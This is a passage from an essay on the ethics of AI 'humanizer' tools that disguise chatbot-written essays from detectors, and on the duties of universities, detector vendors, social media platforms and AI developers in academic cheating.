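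A company can have good reasons to make both a detector and a humanizer. Developers can't test a detector properly without disguised text, and the Pangram researchers built a humanizer for that purpose. But selling both creates a conflict of interest. A university that pays for a detector expects the company to do its best to catch disguised essays, while a student who pays for a humanizer expects the company to do its best to get her essay past detectors. The company can't do both for the same essay. There is no evidence that Superhuman or anyone else has weakened a detector to suit its humanizer, but a university can't check, and a company will be tempted to weaken one as long as both products make money.

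Superhuman's stated aim of showing readers how a text was produced is a decent reason to buy a detector and a writing recorder, but not to sell a humanizer. The company could reduce the conflict by publishing how often its detectors catch its own humanizer's output, and by switching the humanizer off for the accounts of universities that buy its detectors. The simplest remedy would be to stop selling either the detectors or the humanizer.

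Eric Wang, QuillBot's vice president of research, told NBC News that students will stay afraid until educators talk to them about how they use AI instead of automatically taking off marks. Once that happens, he said, it will "not matter whether you do or don't sound like AI". This is sensible advice, and if universities followed it, they and their students would have little use for QuillBot's detector or humanizer.

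### Did universities create the market?

Some critics put much of the blame on universities. BERA's *What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence?*, an early 2023 blog post by two academics, argues that when universities treat academic integrity as a security problem, they unwittingly sustain both the private companies that help students cheat and those that police them. The two academics were surprised to learn that essay mills also used Turnitin, attaching a clean plagiarism report to each essay they sold. A Turnitin employee told them that any private company could buy the software. If that was still true later, it may help explain how the sellers of detector scores in Hong Kong got their access, which puzzled Moorhouse and Jia.

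Moorhouse and Jia similarly argue that universities inadvertently created the market in detection scores. They ask vendors to find anyone reselling access and cut them off. Universities' spending on detection is easier to see. The Markup (2025) reports that College of the Canyons, a community college in California, signed a $47,000 contract with Turnitin that year for plagiarism and AI detection, bringing its total spending with the company to over half a million dollars.

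The argument fits honest customers well, since they buy humanizers because they fear a detector and most would stop if universities switched detectors off. It applies less well to students who have a chatbot write their essays. Without detectors they wouldn't need to pay for a disguise, but they would still hand in the essays. Ending the policing would therefore shrink the humanizer market, but it wouldn't give students a reason to do the work unless universities also changed their assignments. This is probably consistent with the BERA piece, which describes cheating as a symptom of universities that treat students as consumers and leave them overworked and disconnected.

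Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at UC San Diego, objects to the debate's focus on universities. She told NBC News that they have to fix "problems that they didn't create", and she wants more pressure on governments to regulate AI and the cheating industry. She doesn't defend detection, and tells faculty not to bother banning AI in unsupervised work or trying to prove that a student used it. Morgan Sanchez, a sociologist at San José State University, described the conversations with flagged students as "uncompensated labor". Instructors have these conversations partly because other people sell students tools for avoiding their coursework.

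Universities chose to rely on unsupervised essays and unreliable detection scores, and only they can change that. But a victim's poor precautions don't excuse the person who takes advantage of them, so a company that sells humanizers can't defend itself by saying that universities should have expected to be deceived.

### What platforms and AI developers owe

Social media companies' duties are the easiest to state. They should at least enforce labels on paid promotion, and they should refuse adverts that offer students a way to deceive their instructors. In one TikTok video, Carter Smith, an influencer with 6.5 million followers on the platform, shows how an app called Grubby AI can make a ChatGPT essay look as if a person wrote it. The Star reports that the video carried no advertising label, although Smith had previously identified himself as a paid partner of the app. Lepora and Goodin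 count people as complicit if they knew or should have known, so a platform that has received a report about such an advert can no longer plead ignorance.

Unpaid videos are a harder case because some of the people who make them may just be giving advice. Foltýnek and Newton found that many popular videos explain how to get past detectors. Banning the subject would also remove criticism of detectors and advice for falsely accused students. A platform could leave such videos up but stop recommending them to school pupils, which would restrict free speech very little.

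Companies are also responsible for the advertising they hire others to make. A TikTok account promoted Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, with a video in which a young woman had it do a five-page school lab report. Perplexity said that an advertising agency had "taken liberties" and that the company had cut ties with the agency. Since Perplexity could end the relationship, it could presumably have set stricter terms at the start.

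AI developers are less directly involved in students' essays, but many humanizers are wrappers around their models. If a developer learns that a business customer advertises ways around university checks, it could close the customer's account, much as PayPal planned to drop essay mills. This would inconvenience small sellers more than large ones. VentureBeat reports that Undetectable AI doesn't build on mainstream models, and anyone can run an openly available model without the developer's permission.

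Developers have more control over their own stores. The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter, complained that OpenAI hosted humanizers in its ChatGPT store while maintaining that AI detection didn't work, and concluded that the company was either selling a product it knew was useless or lying about detection. Neither has to be true. OpenAI had good reason to doubt detectors, since its own, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, according to Santa Clara University. OpenAI withdrew it six months later. The better complaint is that OpenAI featured humanizers in its store when it could have refused to list them.

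The Cheat Sheet also accused OpenAI of promising to watermark its text and never doing so. A watermark would help universities identify AI-written essays that students hand in unchanged. It would do little against humanizers, since a paraphrasing model removed nearly all trace of Google's watermark, and it might even increase demand for them. Developers may still owe universities a watermark if they can make one that rarely flags human writing, but universities would still have to change their assignments.

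Bertram Gallant also wants technology companies to make it harder for students to cheat with their products. This is difficult for a chatbot, because a request to write 1,500 words on the causes of a war could come from a student, a teacher preparing a model answer or someone who is just curious. The demand is more reasonable for AI agents, which carry out tasks on websites by themselves. Comet can complete assignments from start to finish. *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?* (Rowsell, 2026) describes an app called Einstein AI, which in February 2026 briefly offered to attend students' lectures and write their assignments. When an agent submits a quiz on a university's course site, the pages it uses name the course, the student and the task, so its developer could block submission there by default and let the university switch it on for students who need it, for example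 because of a disability.
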